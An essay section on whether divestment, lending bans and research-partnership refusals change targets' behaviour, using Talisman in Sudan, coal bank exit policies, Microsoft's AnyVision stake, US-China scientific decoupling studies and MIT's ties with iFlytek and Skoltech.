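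Talisman gave in to the pressure and agreed in October 2002 to sell its stake for about US$750 million to ONGC Videsh, the overseas arm of India's state oil company. The sale closed in March 2003. Talisman's chief executive, Jim Buckee, said that worries about Sudan had been holding down the share price more than the project's value to the company justified. If he was right, the pressure on Talisman's shares was far greater than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula would predict. Although Sudan was a small part of Talisman's business, it greatly affected the company's reputation, and the bill in Congress had threatened to cut off its access to American investors.

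The campaign changed Talisman's conduct but did little to slow the oil project. The consortium kept pumping, and Sudan's oil production roughly doubled over the next five years. The war in the south ended with a peace agreement in January 2005, but the sale is unlikely to have brought it about, because the two sides had signed a framework for it in July 2002, before Talisman agreed to sell. The consortium also lost its only Western member, which had to answer to critical shareholders and had begun publishing reports on its conduct in Sudan. ONGC Videsh belonged to a government that wanted foreign oil, and it faced much less pressure of that kind.

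Something similar happens when American companies sell polluting factories. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu used data from the US Environmental Protection Agency to track such plants after they were sold. Companies tended to sell them after an environmental scandal or accident, but the plants polluted as much under their new owners as before. The buyers faced weaker environmental pressure and often had a joint venture or supply relationship with the seller, so a company could keep doing business with a plant it had sold.

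After the sales, the sellers talked up their environmental policies in calls with investors, received better ratings for their environmental and social record, and spent less on complying with regulations. Duchin and colleagues found most of these patterns only in sales of polluting plants, which suggests that companies sold them because of environmental pressure rather than for ordinary business reasons. The pressure was strong enough to make companies sell, but it had no effect on the pollution because it was on the owner rather than the plant.

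### Banks that stopped lending to coal

The best evidence that withholding money can work comes from coal. Many banks have adopted policies that limit or end their lending to coal companies. Green and Vallee (2023), in *Can Finance Save the World?*, scored each bank's policy by how strict it was and recorded when it took effect, then combined this with records of which companies had borrowed from which banks. This let them compare heavily exposed coal companies, whose usual banks later adopted strict policies, with companies whose banks kept lending. The method is similar to difference-in-differences, and it helps separate the effect of the policies from the effects of cheap gas and new regulations, which were hurting coal at the same time.

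The exposed companies received less financing, could replace only a limited amount of it through other lenders or other kinds of finance, and were more likely to close their coal power plants. In an early 2024 version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee estimated that the policies had prevented about one gigaton of emissions, measured as carbon dioxide. The published version lowers the estimate to 0.62 gigatons. That is roughly two weeks of the world's coal emissions, which total about 15 gigatons of carbon dioxide a year. The effect is modest on a global scale, but many economists had expected the tactic to have no effect.

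The estimated total is less certain than the closures, because customers of a closed plant still need electricity. If some of that electricity comes from coal plants whose owners have banks more willing to lend, the estimate is too high.

Other research on coal suggests the opposite. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) studied banks that limited lending to companies engaged in mountaintop removal, a form of mining that blasts away the tops of mountains to reach the coal. They used the banks' different adoption dates to compare borrowers before and after the limits, and found no meaningful changes.

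The number of banks that refuse may explain part of the difference. In slides on their study, Green and Vallée note that exit policies should raise the cost of funding, or cut it off, if they are widespread enough or if something stops capital from moving freely. Capital moves less freely in lending than in the stock market. A bank that has dealt with a company for years knows its finances and collateral, and a new bank has to learn about them before it can offer the same terms. A power plant also needs a very large loan, which few lenders can provide and which the company has to refinance every few years. While a shareholder who sells needs only one buyer, a coal company whose bank leaves may have to persuade several lenders.

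### Microsoft and AnyVision

AnyVision, an Israeli start-up founded in 2015, sold software that picks out faces in live camera footage and follows people from one camera to the next. In June 2019 M12, Microsoft's venture capital arm, joined a $74 million funding round for the company. Microsoft had recently published ethical principles for facial recognition, which ruled out deploying it where it would put democratic freedoms at risk. As a condition of the investment, AnyVision agreed to follow these principles and gave Microsoft the right to audit it.

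Four months later, Solon (2019) reported in *Why did Microsoft fund an Israeli firm that surveils West Bank Palestinians?* that AnyVision's software powered a secret military surveillance project throughout the West Bank. Solon relied on five anonymous sources, and also reported that AnyVision had won Israel's top defence prize in 2018 for classified work. AnyVision acknowledged supplying facial recognition for 27 checkpoints where Palestinians cross into Israel, but denied any involvement in the wider project.

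Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, audited the company with colleagues from his law firm. M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), published in March, said the available evidence showed that AnyVision's technology had never powered a mass surveillance programme in the West Bank. It added that the auditors could not substantiate a breach of Microsoft's conditions. They had interviewed employees and outsiders, examined technical documents and visited AnyVision's offices. But Globes' *Microsoft to sell AnyVision stake* noted that legal restrictions kept some sensitive information from them. Neither an audit with that gap nor five anonymous sources can settle whether a classified project existed.

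Microsoft sold its stake anyway. According to the joint statement, a minority investor does not generally get the oversight that Microsoft has over its own technology. Microsoft also stopped making minority investments in any company that sells facial recognition, and said it would concentrate on commercial relationships, which give it more control. A small shareholder can do little more than complain or sell, while a supplier can switch off its product. Microsoft did this with some services used by the Israeli military in September 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025).

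AnyVision laid off half its staff and cut research and sales, according to an April 2020 Reuters report summarised in *SoftBank, Eldridge lead $235 million funding in Israel's AnyVision* (Podder, 2021). The report's sources blamed both Microsoft's exit and the pandemic, which had shrunk customers' budgets. Because both came in the same month, it is hard to tell how much damage Microsoft's exit did. By September AnyVision said that most of the employees it had put on leave were back.

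AnyVision's military work moved to a new company. In September 2020 Globes' *Rafael, AnyVision shareholders in talks on facial recognition JV* reported that AnyVision's shareholders and Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms manufacturer, would each own half of a joint venture. AnyVision would transfer its military activities, including know-how and patents, to the venture and keep its civilian and homeland security business. Industry sources told Globes that Microsoft's exit might have persuaded AnyVision to do this. Rafael wanted to enter the AI market and export more, and Calcalist's *Rafael enters the computer vision market* put its planned investment at tens of millions of dollars. By December the venture, SightX, had a first product, which gave drones and robots automatic detection for urban warfare.

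If the industry sources were right, Microsoft's refusal helped move AnyVision's military work to Rafael, a partner with more money for it and no commitment to Microsoft's principles. Rafael might have sought the deal anyway. In either case, the work continued, and Microsoft no longer had a right to audit any of it.

The civilian business found new investors too. In July 2021, 16 months after Microsoft announced its exit, SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and Eldridge, an American investment company, led a $235 million funding round, more than three times the size of the round Microsoft had joined. SoftBank itself contributed only $25 million, according to Calcalist's *Facial recognition firm Oosto, formerly AnyVision, sold for $125M after raising $352M*. At the time, users of AnyVision's software included the oil company BP, the department store Macy's and Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles.

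### From AnyVision to Oosto to Metropolis

AnyVision renamed itself Oosto in October 2021 and sold systems that control access to buildings, raise an alert when a camera spots someone on a watchlist, and analyse video. It started a research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University that ended in 2023, and neither side publicly explained why. That year Oosto cut 10 of its 95 jobs, and Biometric Update's *Oosto branching out with cloud to edge pivot* mentioned unconfirmed reports that the company was seeking defence contracts in the Middle East.

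In January 2025 Metropolis, an American company that runs car parks, bought Oosto for $125 million, paid mostly in Metropolis shares. Investors had valued the start-up at $500 million in 2019 and had put a total of $352 million into it. Calcalist estimated Oosto's annual revenue at $10 million, while Biometric Update's *Oosto bought for $125M, far less than $352M raised* cites an estimate of $20 million. Oosto's customers had included Deloitte, Morgan Stanley, Ford and Verizon.

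Calcalist attributes the decline partly to the damage that the West Bank allegations did to Oosto's reputation, and notes that Bosch's investment arm also pulled out. Stigma may well have driven customers away. But Oosto raised $235 million after Microsoft left and was still earning at most $20 million a year several years later, so it was short of sales rather than investors. No comparison with similar start-ups shows how Oosto would have done if Microsoft had stayed.

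The technology has lasted longer than the company. Metropolis added live facial recognition to its products through Oosto, and in November 2025 Metropolis raised $1.6 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. SoftBank and Eldridge were again among the investors. *How Metropolis built a $5 billion AI infrastructure company* (Lazarus, 2026) describes its plan for cameras that recognise customers in car parks, petrol stations, hotel lobbies and shops, so they can pay without a ticket or card. Metropolis's chief executive says consumers should control where the cameras recognise them, but he does not intend to scale back the use of biometrics.

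The Israeli army did not depend on AnyVision either. It used software from another company, Corsight, when it introduced facial recognition in Gaza, according to Boing Boing's *Israel using mass facial recognition tech on Gazans* (2024).

### When money is hard to replace

Talisman's oil stake and AnyVision's military work both went to state-owned companies with strategic reasons to want them. A state that values a project for oil or weapons may fund it at a return that private investors would reject, so even a complete private boycott might not stop it. Berk and van Binsbergen's 80% threshold doesn't account for such buyers, who may matter most for a state-linked AI developer.

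Private money matters more to a developer that no state would rescue, especially if the developer is running out of cash. Start-ups are more vulnerable than oil companies when investors refuse to fund them, because many start-ups spend more than they earn and need a new funding round every year or two. Microsoft sold existing shares, which took no cash out of AnyVision. But if SoftBank, Eldridge and the other 2021 investors had refused to put in new money, AnyVision would probably have had to shrink much further or sell itself years earlier.

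Large AI developers may also come to resemble coal companies as they borrow to build data centres. Few banks can arrange loans of many billions of dollars, and lenders need to understand how quickly the chips securing such a loan lose value. If several of those banks refused together, a developer could lose months looking for other lenders. If only one refused, it would probably just lose the business to a competitor.

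## Chinese researchers and companies cut off from American partners

Since 2018 the US government has pressed American scientists and companies to stop working with Chinese ones. Economists have followed tens of thousands of scientists in both countries, and thousands of companies, to see what happened to those who lost partners. Their studies provide the most detailed measurements from any case of what a target loses when its partners leave and how much it can replace.

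### How Washington applied the pressure

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, from November 2018 to early 2022. Prosecutors brought only 77 cases, according to *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). Few included espionage charges, and many concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income while they held American federal grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, had begun similar inquiries in August 2018. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports that these had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that 90% of the disclosed cases involved China.

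The China Initiative deterred far more people than it prosecuted. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin et al., 2025) cites a 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Of the scientists who had recently done research involving China, 16% had ended or suspended a collaboration early. Their most common reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from Chinese colleagues because of the Initiative.

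The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that can receive certain American goods and technologies only under licence. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) counts 3 Chinese firms on it in 1997 and 345 in 2022. In 2019 the department added Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, and 68 of its affiliates. Google could no longer provide services for Huawei's phones, so Huawei developed its own operating system. The list also includes AI developers such as iFlytek and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

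The pressure continued after the China Initiative. In May 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill that would stop researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions and individuals. The ban would cover co-authored papers, shared data and joint supervision of students, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), an article opposing the bill in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

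All of this is state pressure, so it offers limited evidence about voluntary refusals. American biologists who dropped Chinese co-authors in 2019 were often protecting their grants or careers. They weren't necessarily objecting to anything their co-authors had done, so their co-authors couldn't win them back by changing their behavior. These cases can help show what researchers lose when a collaboration ends, but not whether a voluntary refusal would change a target's conduct.

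A lone refusal probably also does less harm than the government's pressure did. The government pressured American partners across the country at once, so a Chinese chemist who lost one could not easily find another. If a single American laboratory refuses to work with him, he can try the next one.

### What Chinese scientists lost

Aghion and colleagues used Scopus, a database of academic papers, to find Chinese scientists who had depended heavily on foreign co-authors between 2008 and 2012. They compared 23,662 scientists in the top tenth for dependence on Americans, who had no European co-authors, with a control group of 17,858 in the top tenth for dependence on Europeans, who had no American co-authors. They followed both groups from 2013 to 2021 and adjusted for differences in field, seniority, earlier output and the quality of earlier co-authors. They measured changes from 2015 because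 scientists might have anticipated a crackdown after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

After 2018 the treated scientists wrote fewer papers with Americans. They mostly kept their old American partners but found fewer new ones. Their chance of publishing with a new American co-author in a given year fell by about 2 percentage points from 24%, while their chance of publishing with one they had worked with for more than five years rose by 1.5 points from 10%. They replaced the missing Americans with new co-authors from elsewhere, and were as likely as the control group to gain a new co-author of any nationality.

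But the new co-authors were not as strong. Aghion and colleagues measured this with the H-index, which is 15 for a scientist who has written 15 papers with at least 15 citations each. The co-authors' average H-index fell relative to the control group, and the gap had not closed by 2021. The treated scientists' own work suffered too:

| Per scientist per year | Average before 2018 | Estimated effect | Change |
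|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3.06 | −0.074 | −2% |
| Papers in the top 5% of journals | 0.179 | −0.016 | −9% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 0.043 | −0.006 | −14% |
| Citations | 63.6 | −3.9 | −6% |
| Average H-index of co-authors | 14.9 | −0.41 | −3% |

The scientists therefore published almost as much as before, but less of it was first-rate. Other Chinese authors also cited them less, so Americans ignoring Chinese work does not fully explain the fall in citations.

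Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. Citations of the two groups were already diverging before 2018, by more than chance would plausibly explain (p = 0.006), so the 6% figure may partly reflect an older trend. The same test found no significant earlier divergence for top journals or the most cited papers. However, the top-journal result depends on which journals count as top. With Scopus's own ranking, the fall shrinks to about 2% and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With the top 10% of journals instead of the top 5%, it is about 5% and statistically significant.

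### Why one co-author mattered so much

Aghion and colleagues found that the treated scientists lost much more output than their American co-authors' share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors was American, the American share counted as a quarter of a paper. Counted this way, the treated scientists lost 0.004 top-journal papers a year with American co-authors, but their total output of top-journal papers fell by 0.016, four times as much. That is as if a whole four-author paper disappeared when its one American author left.

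A loss four times the contribution implies a replacement share of −3, where zero would mean the target found no substitute. This may be partly because counting people understates what the Americans did. In most sciences, the last author on a paper is the senior researcher who provides guidance and resources. Chinese scientists who had relied mainly on American last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals. Those who had relied on Americans in the middle of the author list, who usually play a supporting role, had no measurable loss. This comparison is only suggestive, because the scientists who relied on last authors were already on a different trend before 2018. It also leaves out computer science, where papers often list authors alphabetically.

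The ratio of four is imprecise because the total loss has a standard error of 0.006. Even if the 0.004 were exact, the ratio could plausibly be anything from about 1 to 7.

As in the German case, the strongest scientists lost the most. Scientists in the treated group who ranked in the top third by citations before 2013 lost about 13% of their yearly citations, while the rest lost about 6%. Losses were also larger in fields that Americans dominated, such as parts of chemistry and materials science, where a leading scientist has few peers outside the United States to collaborate with.

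### A large loss and an unchanged trend

The treated group makes up only about 5% of Chinese researchers. Together they lost about 355 top-journal papers a year, roughly 1% of China's output in 2017. To estimate the loss for the whole country, Aghion and colleagues took the fall in American co-authors' share of Chinese research and multiplied it by the ratios they had found in the treated group:

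| | American share, 2017 | American share, 2021 | Ratio of total to proportional loss | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 4% |
| Citations | 7% | 4% | 3.4 | 10% |
| Papers in top journals | 12% | 7% | 4 | 20% |

The European share stayed constant over the same years, which makes it less likely that the American share fell only because Chinese scientists needed foreigners less. On this estimate, China would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 60,000, and would have matched Europe.

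Yet Aghion and colleagues also call the aggregate effect "relatively modest" and say that China's upward trend was unchanged. A country's output can be lower than it would otherwise have been and still keep growing. For example, if China's output of top papers grew by 10% a year, and losing American partners meant it produced 60,000 instead of 72,000, it would reach 72,000 about two years late. The estimates for all papers and for top-journal papers differ because Americans took part in few Chinese papers overall but in many of the best.

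The 20% figure is much less certain than the results for individual scientists. If the true ratio is between 1 and 7, the national loss is between about 5% and 35%. The calculation also assumes that scientists with weaker American ties lost as much per missing co-author as the most dependent ones did, which nobody has tested. Scientists probably found it easier to replace an American they had once shared a dataset with than one who had run their whole project.

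### Why other studies found smaller losses

A similar study by Li and Wang (2024) also concluded that the pressure harmed Chinese scientists with American partners, but its estimate is considerably smaller. Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to how Li and Wang chose their groups. Li and Wang counted anyone with at least one American co-author between 2010 and 2014 as treated, which included many scientists with little to lose. They also matched treated and control scientists on how much they had published in the years just before 2018.

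Such matching can hide a loss. Suppose every treated scientist publishes one paper a year, while each scientist in the control pool has an even chance of publishing one. Matching on recent output selects control scientists who happened to publish every year, and their average then falls back to half a paper. Even if the China Initiative had no effect, the treated group would appear to gain half a paper a year relative to the control group, so a real loss of that size would appear as no change.

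Aghion and colleagues have an interest in this argument because it favours their estimate, but the arithmetic is right. Most of their results on quality held when they relaxed their rule and counted anyone with at least one American co-author as treated, so the matching may matter more than the definition of the treated group.

In a study revised in 2025, Flynn and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in the average output of China-based scientists. They compared the output, from 2013 to 2019, of 5,983 scientists who had mostly cited American research with that of 5,994 who had mostly cited British research. The estimated fall in the first group's output was about 2% relative to the second. Weighting the papers by journal standing made no difference.

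The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both estimate that the number of papers fell by about 2%. They disagree mainly about quality. Flynn and colleagues also studied dependence on American papers rather than American co-authors, and Chinese scientists could still read those papers. Their data stop in 2019, the year after the China Initiative began, while the loss of citations that Aghion and colleagues found seems to have grown up to 2021.

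Reading habits did change, however. Adapting Iaria and colleagues' method, Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 the share of references from China-based teams to recent American papers fell by about 10% relative to British ones. The drop was larger for the most influential recent work, but still far smaller than the drop between the warring camps after 1914. American teams cited Chinese papers as often as before.

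### Companies on the Entity List

Cao and colleagues identified 182 listed companies in a worldwide patent database. They matched those added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted Chinese companies in the same industry that had similar patent histories, then compared how the two groups' patent applications changed. The listed companies filed 9.9% fewer patents than they otherwise would have. The fall was 14.0% when frequently cited patents were given more weight.

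The decline in patents came entirely from companies that had worked with American inventors before they were listed. Companies without such ties did not file fewer patents after their listing, and on some measures filed more. This fits the evidence on scientists, but it does not prove that losing American collaborators caused the decline, because companies with those ties may also have relied more on American chips and software, which the listing restricts directly.

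On average, listed companies later worked less with American and European inventors and more with inventors from advanced Asian economies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The growth in Asian partnerships came from listed companies that had not worked with Americans before. Companies that had lost American partners worked less with Asian inventors too, and more with Europeans. An average can therefore make it look as if a target has replaced its partners when the companies that lost them have not.

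Companies in the top tenth of their industry by patents held lost less than others, as did companies in industries where China was already close to the American level. If a state-linked developer is already near the frontier, an American refusal will probably slow it less than these averages suggest.

The listings also affected companies that were not on the list. Chinese companies working in the same technologies as the listed ones filed fewer patents, as did those in "downstream" fields, whose inventions build on those technologies. Companies in "upstream" fields, whose inventions the sanctioned fields build on, filed slightly more. For example, if a listed chip designer can no longer buy American design tools, a Chinese maker of such tools gains a customer and a reason to improve them. Cao and colleagues expect that sanctions may have little long-run effect on Chinese companies' innovation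 as China's own capacity grows.

Universities on the list lost American partners too. *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, by Lu and Xiao, examines seven universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, which have long-standing ties to China's defence industry, although Lu and Xiao describe them as civilian. All seven were on the list by the end of 2020. Their joint papers with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then fell sharply, while their papers with other Chinese institutions and with other countries kept increasing until 2023. Lu and Xiao do not estimate how much of this was due to the listing, but one would expect this pattern if research moved to other partners.

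### What it cost the United States

The lost partnerships hurt American scientists as well. Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had collaborators in China to 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. After the NIH inquiries began, those with Chinese collaborators published 2.1% fewer papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and citations of their PubMed papers fell by about 10%. The effects were already significant in 2019, before the pandemic. In interviews, scientists blamed reduced NIH funding, the loss of Chinese students and collaborators, and their own reluctance to start new projects with China.

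Aghion and colleagues consider the loss per scientist similar in the two countries, though the American figures cover only the life sciences. China lost more in total because more of its scientists were involved. In 2018, about 146,000 Chinese researchers had American collaborators, while about 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. If each lost the same amount, the United States lost about two-thirds as much research as China did. For someone who wants to slow China relative to the United States, the gain would therefore be only about a third of China's loss.

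The pressure also drove away people the United States would have liked to keep. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016, with a larger effect among graduates of top universities. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. Some of these effects reached people with no professional ties to China, so Flynn and colleagues attribute them mainly to a sense of hostility rather than formal rules.

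American companies that had worked with Chinese inventors also filed fewer patents after their field came under sanctions. Cao and colleagues found no significant change for American companies as a whole, so others in those fields seem to have made up the difference.

### What papers and patents leave out

A laboratory can become better at building drones or language models without publishing anything. Citations measure how much other scholars use a piece of work, so they are a reasonable guide to the quality of basic research but a poor guide to what an army can do with software. Patents are closer to products, but a company may file fewer because it has lost its foreign markets or prefers secrecy. Some of the 9.9% fall could therefore reflect fewer filings rather than less invention.

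Chinese policy may have affected the counts too. In March 2020, the government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. If scientists with American partners responded more strongly than those with European ones, some of their apparent loss came from publishing elsewhere.

The European comparison group has a different weakness, because Europeans were also becoming wary of China. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, Britain's national research funder spent £112 million on joint projects with China in 2016 and only £400,000 in 2022. If the comparison group was losing British partners, the true effect of losing American ones was larger than the estimates. Aghion and colleagues checked for another form of contamination and found no sign that the treated scientists had turned to the comparison group or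 its European co-authors after 2018.

All these studies also cover short periods. Many research projects take several years, so a collaboration that never began in 2019 might not reduce the number of papers until 2023. On the other hand, scientists who were still adjusting to new partners in 2021 may have caught up since. The pandemic overlaps with the last two years of most of the data. It disrupted work with both Europe and America, but not necessarily equally.

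Nobody has estimated the effect on AI separately, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Aghion and colleagues suspect that the loss was smaller in fields the Chinese government prioritizes, such as facial recognition, but they have not tested this. A government that wants a technology can pay for more staff, equipment and foreign visitors, as Stellenbosch did on a much smaller scale. If Aghion and colleagues are right, the average effect on Chinese science overstates the effect on the work that worries refusers most.

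### Fewer joint papers on AI

American and Chinese researchers have written a shrinking share of their AI papers together since about 2019. ASPI's data cover more than 7 million papers on 74 critical technologies, of which AI is only a part. The US share of China's international collaborations in these technologies fell from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter now, though the United States is still China's largest partner. When collaboration is measured relative to the two countries' research output, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to 8th among China's partners between 2005 and 2024, and Pakistan and Iran also moved up.

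Studies of AI research alone show a similar shift. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers published between 2000 and 2025, and describe the years since 2022 as a "strategic bifurcation". According to The Wire China, their data show American-Chinese collaboration on AI peaking in 2019. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in international collaboration on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to a drop in papers co-written by American and Chinese researchers.

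The exact turning point depends on the database. ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, counted about 3% more joint AI papers in 2021 than in 2020. But in a Stanford count reported by Feng in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, the number fell from over 10,000 to about 9,660.

The number of papers with foreign co-authors can grow even as their share falls. Scientific American reported that about 110,000 Chinese articles across all fields had foreign co-authors in 2018, or 26.6% of the total. The share had dropped by 2023, but China's total had almost doubled to 759,000, so the number of articles with foreign co-authors still grew.

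Will Knight of *WIRED* found that American and Chinese laboratories collaborated on 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. According to *The Wire China*, China also overtook the United States in the number of papers presented in 2025, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

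China might have risen even faster at NeurIPS with more American partners. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more impact, though this may be partly because strong researchers are more likely to attract foreign partners. But so few joint papers remain at the conference that further refusals to co-author could have little direct effect. Chinese researchers can also use much American work without an American co-author. Knight found that 106 of the Chinese papers at NeurIPS used Llama, a family of downloadable models from the American company Meta.

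## MIT's broken partnerships with iFlytek and Skoltech

The studies of Chinese scientists and companies average over many lost partnerships, so we can learn little from them about any single one. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended partnerships with two state-linked institutions: iFlytek, a Chinese speech recognition company, in February 2020, and Skoltech, a Russian graduate institute that MIT had helped to found, in February 2022. The US government imposed its own restrictions on iFlytek four months before MIT left, and on Skoltech five months after.

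### Three projects with iFlytek

In June 2018, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) signed a five-year research agreement with iFlytek. MIT News' *CSAIL launches new five-year collaboration with iFlyTek* lists three professors who would take part: Randall Davis on human-computer interaction for health care, Jim Glass on speech processing, and Joshua Tenenbaum on more human-like AI. iFlytek helped pay for the projects, but neither side disclosed the amount.

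A year later Reuters reported on iFlytek's business with the police in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained large numbers of Uighurs, a Muslim minority. According to the version in the Taipei Times (2019), a 2016 procurement notice listed an iFlytek subsidiary as the sole supplier of 25 "voiceprint" systems, which identify people by their voices, to police in the city of Kashgar. Another subsidiary signed a cooperation agreement with Xinjiang's prison administration. The reporters found no evidence that any university had helped create technology for iFlytek or had intended its work to be used in Xinjiang.

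CSAIL replied that its researchers could publish all their results and did not expect immediate applications. Davis said that iFlytek had sent nobody to work in his laboratory and had no exclusive access to his findings. If so, iFlytek learned little from the projects that its competitors could not also read, and it would lose little if MIT left, mainly conversations with the professors and the prestige of MIT's name.

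In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on the Entity List because of the repression in Xinjiang. The White House's technology chief travelled to Boston that November to warn against doing business with companies on the list. Some students and staff also opposed MIT's agreement with iFlytek. MIT ended it in February 2020, 20 months into the planned 60, after a review under tighter rules on Chinese funding, according to The Washington Times (2020). Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, said the university took concerns about security and human rights seriously.

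MIT still had a choice, because American export rules generally exempt research meant for open publication. But the listing came first and cut iFlytek off from much more, including American chips and software, so no later setback to iFlytek can be credited to MIT.

iFlytek doesn't seem to have suffered much. In 2020 it agreed to research Arabic speech recognition and Chinese-Arabic translation with an Egyptian government centre, according to MultiLingual's *iFLYTEK Signs Agreement with Egyptian Ministry*. It released Spark, a large language model, in 2023, and has trained recent versions on Huawei chips. Its revenue rose from about 10 billion yuan in 2019 to more than 23 billion in 2024. It might have grown faster without the American restrictions, but Chinese schools, hospitals and government bodies are among its main customers, and MIT's departure gave them no reason to leave.

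iFlytek had other academic partners too. It gave Rutgers, an American university, $1 million for five years of research on data mining, until the two sides agreed to stop in February 2019, according to Rutgers Business School's *China's iFlytek partners with Rutgers on Big Data Lab*. It also paid Queen's University in Canada about $727,000 for a three-year project on speech processing, The Logic reported. That was close to Glass's subject, so MIT was not the company's only source of foreign academic help with speech.

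### Huawei, SenseTime and the limits of MIT's refusals

MIT had already stopped accepting new projects with Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, in April 2019. The Tech's *MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international proposals* (2019) reports that MIT had fewer than five projects with Huawei and none with ZTE, and that it let existing ones finish. MIT cited federal investigations into whether the companies had broken sanctions. Zuber said that MIT would reconsider if Huawei resolved matters with the US authorities, but a handful of research projects was a small incentive to settle a criminal case.

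Huawei later reached American academics by another route. O'Keeffe (2024) found that since 2022 Huawei had secretly been the sole funder of a research competition run through a Washington foundation. The competition had awarded millions of dollars and attracted proposals from scientists at universities that had banned work with Huawei. South African librarians had similarly used intermediaries to get round a boycott, but they knew whom they were dealing with.

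MIT also had an alliance with SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company, and the two planned to fund 27 projects through it. The US government blacklisted SenseTime in October 2019 as well, and MIT said it would review the relationship, according to *MIT is reviewing research relationship with SenseTime following US blacklist*.

MIT did not boycott China. In its *Letter to the community re. SUSTECH Relationship and Professor Chen*, it defended a $25 million agreement with a Chinese public university. In *Mitigating risk in international and outside professional activities*, Zuber and Lester (2024) describe MIT's approach as selective engagement with targeted risk assessment. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group, objects that such checks miss a lot. Chinese laboratories are rarely listed as recipients of Western grants, but they can still gain knowledge by co-writing papers with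 the recipients.

### An institute built with MIT's help

MIT mattered far more to Skoltech than to iFlytek. In 2011 Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, wanted an economy based on innovation, and the United States was trying to improve relations with Russia. Rafael Reif, MIT's president when it left the partnership, wrote in *Responding to the tragedy in Ukraine* (Reif, 2022) that MIT agreed to help set up Skoltech, a graduate university outside Moscow, at the Russian government's invitation and after consulting the US State Department. Edward Crawley, an MIT professor, became Skoltech's first president.

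The contract required the Skolkovo Foundation, which ran the surrounding technology park, to pay MIT $302.5 million over three years, according to Reiter (2022) in *There’s plenty of idiots on both sides of the Atlantic*. In return, MIT would help with courses, staff training and rules on intellectual property. The College Fix found less money in American government records: $51.5 million in gifts from the foundation between 2014 and 2016, and a $30 million contract with an unnamed Russian source in December 2019. These records may leave out the earliest and largest payments.

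People who worked at Skoltech disagree about what the money bought. One former employee told Reiter that the Americans had only lent their logo. Victor Lempitsky, who had led Skoltech's computer vision group, said MIT had trained the early professors in Boston and some MIT staff had joined in research and helped write courses. The foundation's academic advisers had twice opposed the contract as a waste of money. By 2021, though, Skoltech ranked higher than any other Russian institution on the Nature Index list of young universities.

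MIT renewed its partnership with Skoltech for five years in 2019. MIT News' *MIT Skoltech collaboration enters its third phase* quotes the biologist Phillip Sharp, who argued that scientific exchange makes it harder for people in the US and Russia to demonise one another, and that it had continued even during the Cold War. Sources in the US national security community told GBH News (2020) that the partnership exposed MIT to technology theft and softened Russia's image abroad.

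### Leaving the day after the invasion

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the next day MIT notified Skoltech that it was ending their partnership. MIT's statement, published by GBH News (2022), called this "a rejection of the actions of the Russian government in Ukraine". About a day before the notice, a senior MIT administrator was still defending the university's security reviews to a critic, according to Fortune (2022). MIT named no conditions for resuming the partnership, and it had nothing to offer that could have persuaded Russia to withdraw its army.

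MIT and Skoltech had nine joint projects under way, which began in mid-2020 and were planned to last three years, according to Interfax's *MIT, Skoltech terminate cooperation over Ukrainian situation* (2022). MIT left about 16 months before they were due to end. Skoltech told Interfax that each side would decide whether to keep supporting them.

In August the US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022) announced sanctions that barred Americans from almost all dealings with Skoltech. MIT would have had to leave then anyway, so its decision ended the partnership only about five months early. Staying probably would not have protected Skoltech from the sanctions, since 17 American academics, including the biologist Konstantin Severinov, were still there when they were announced.

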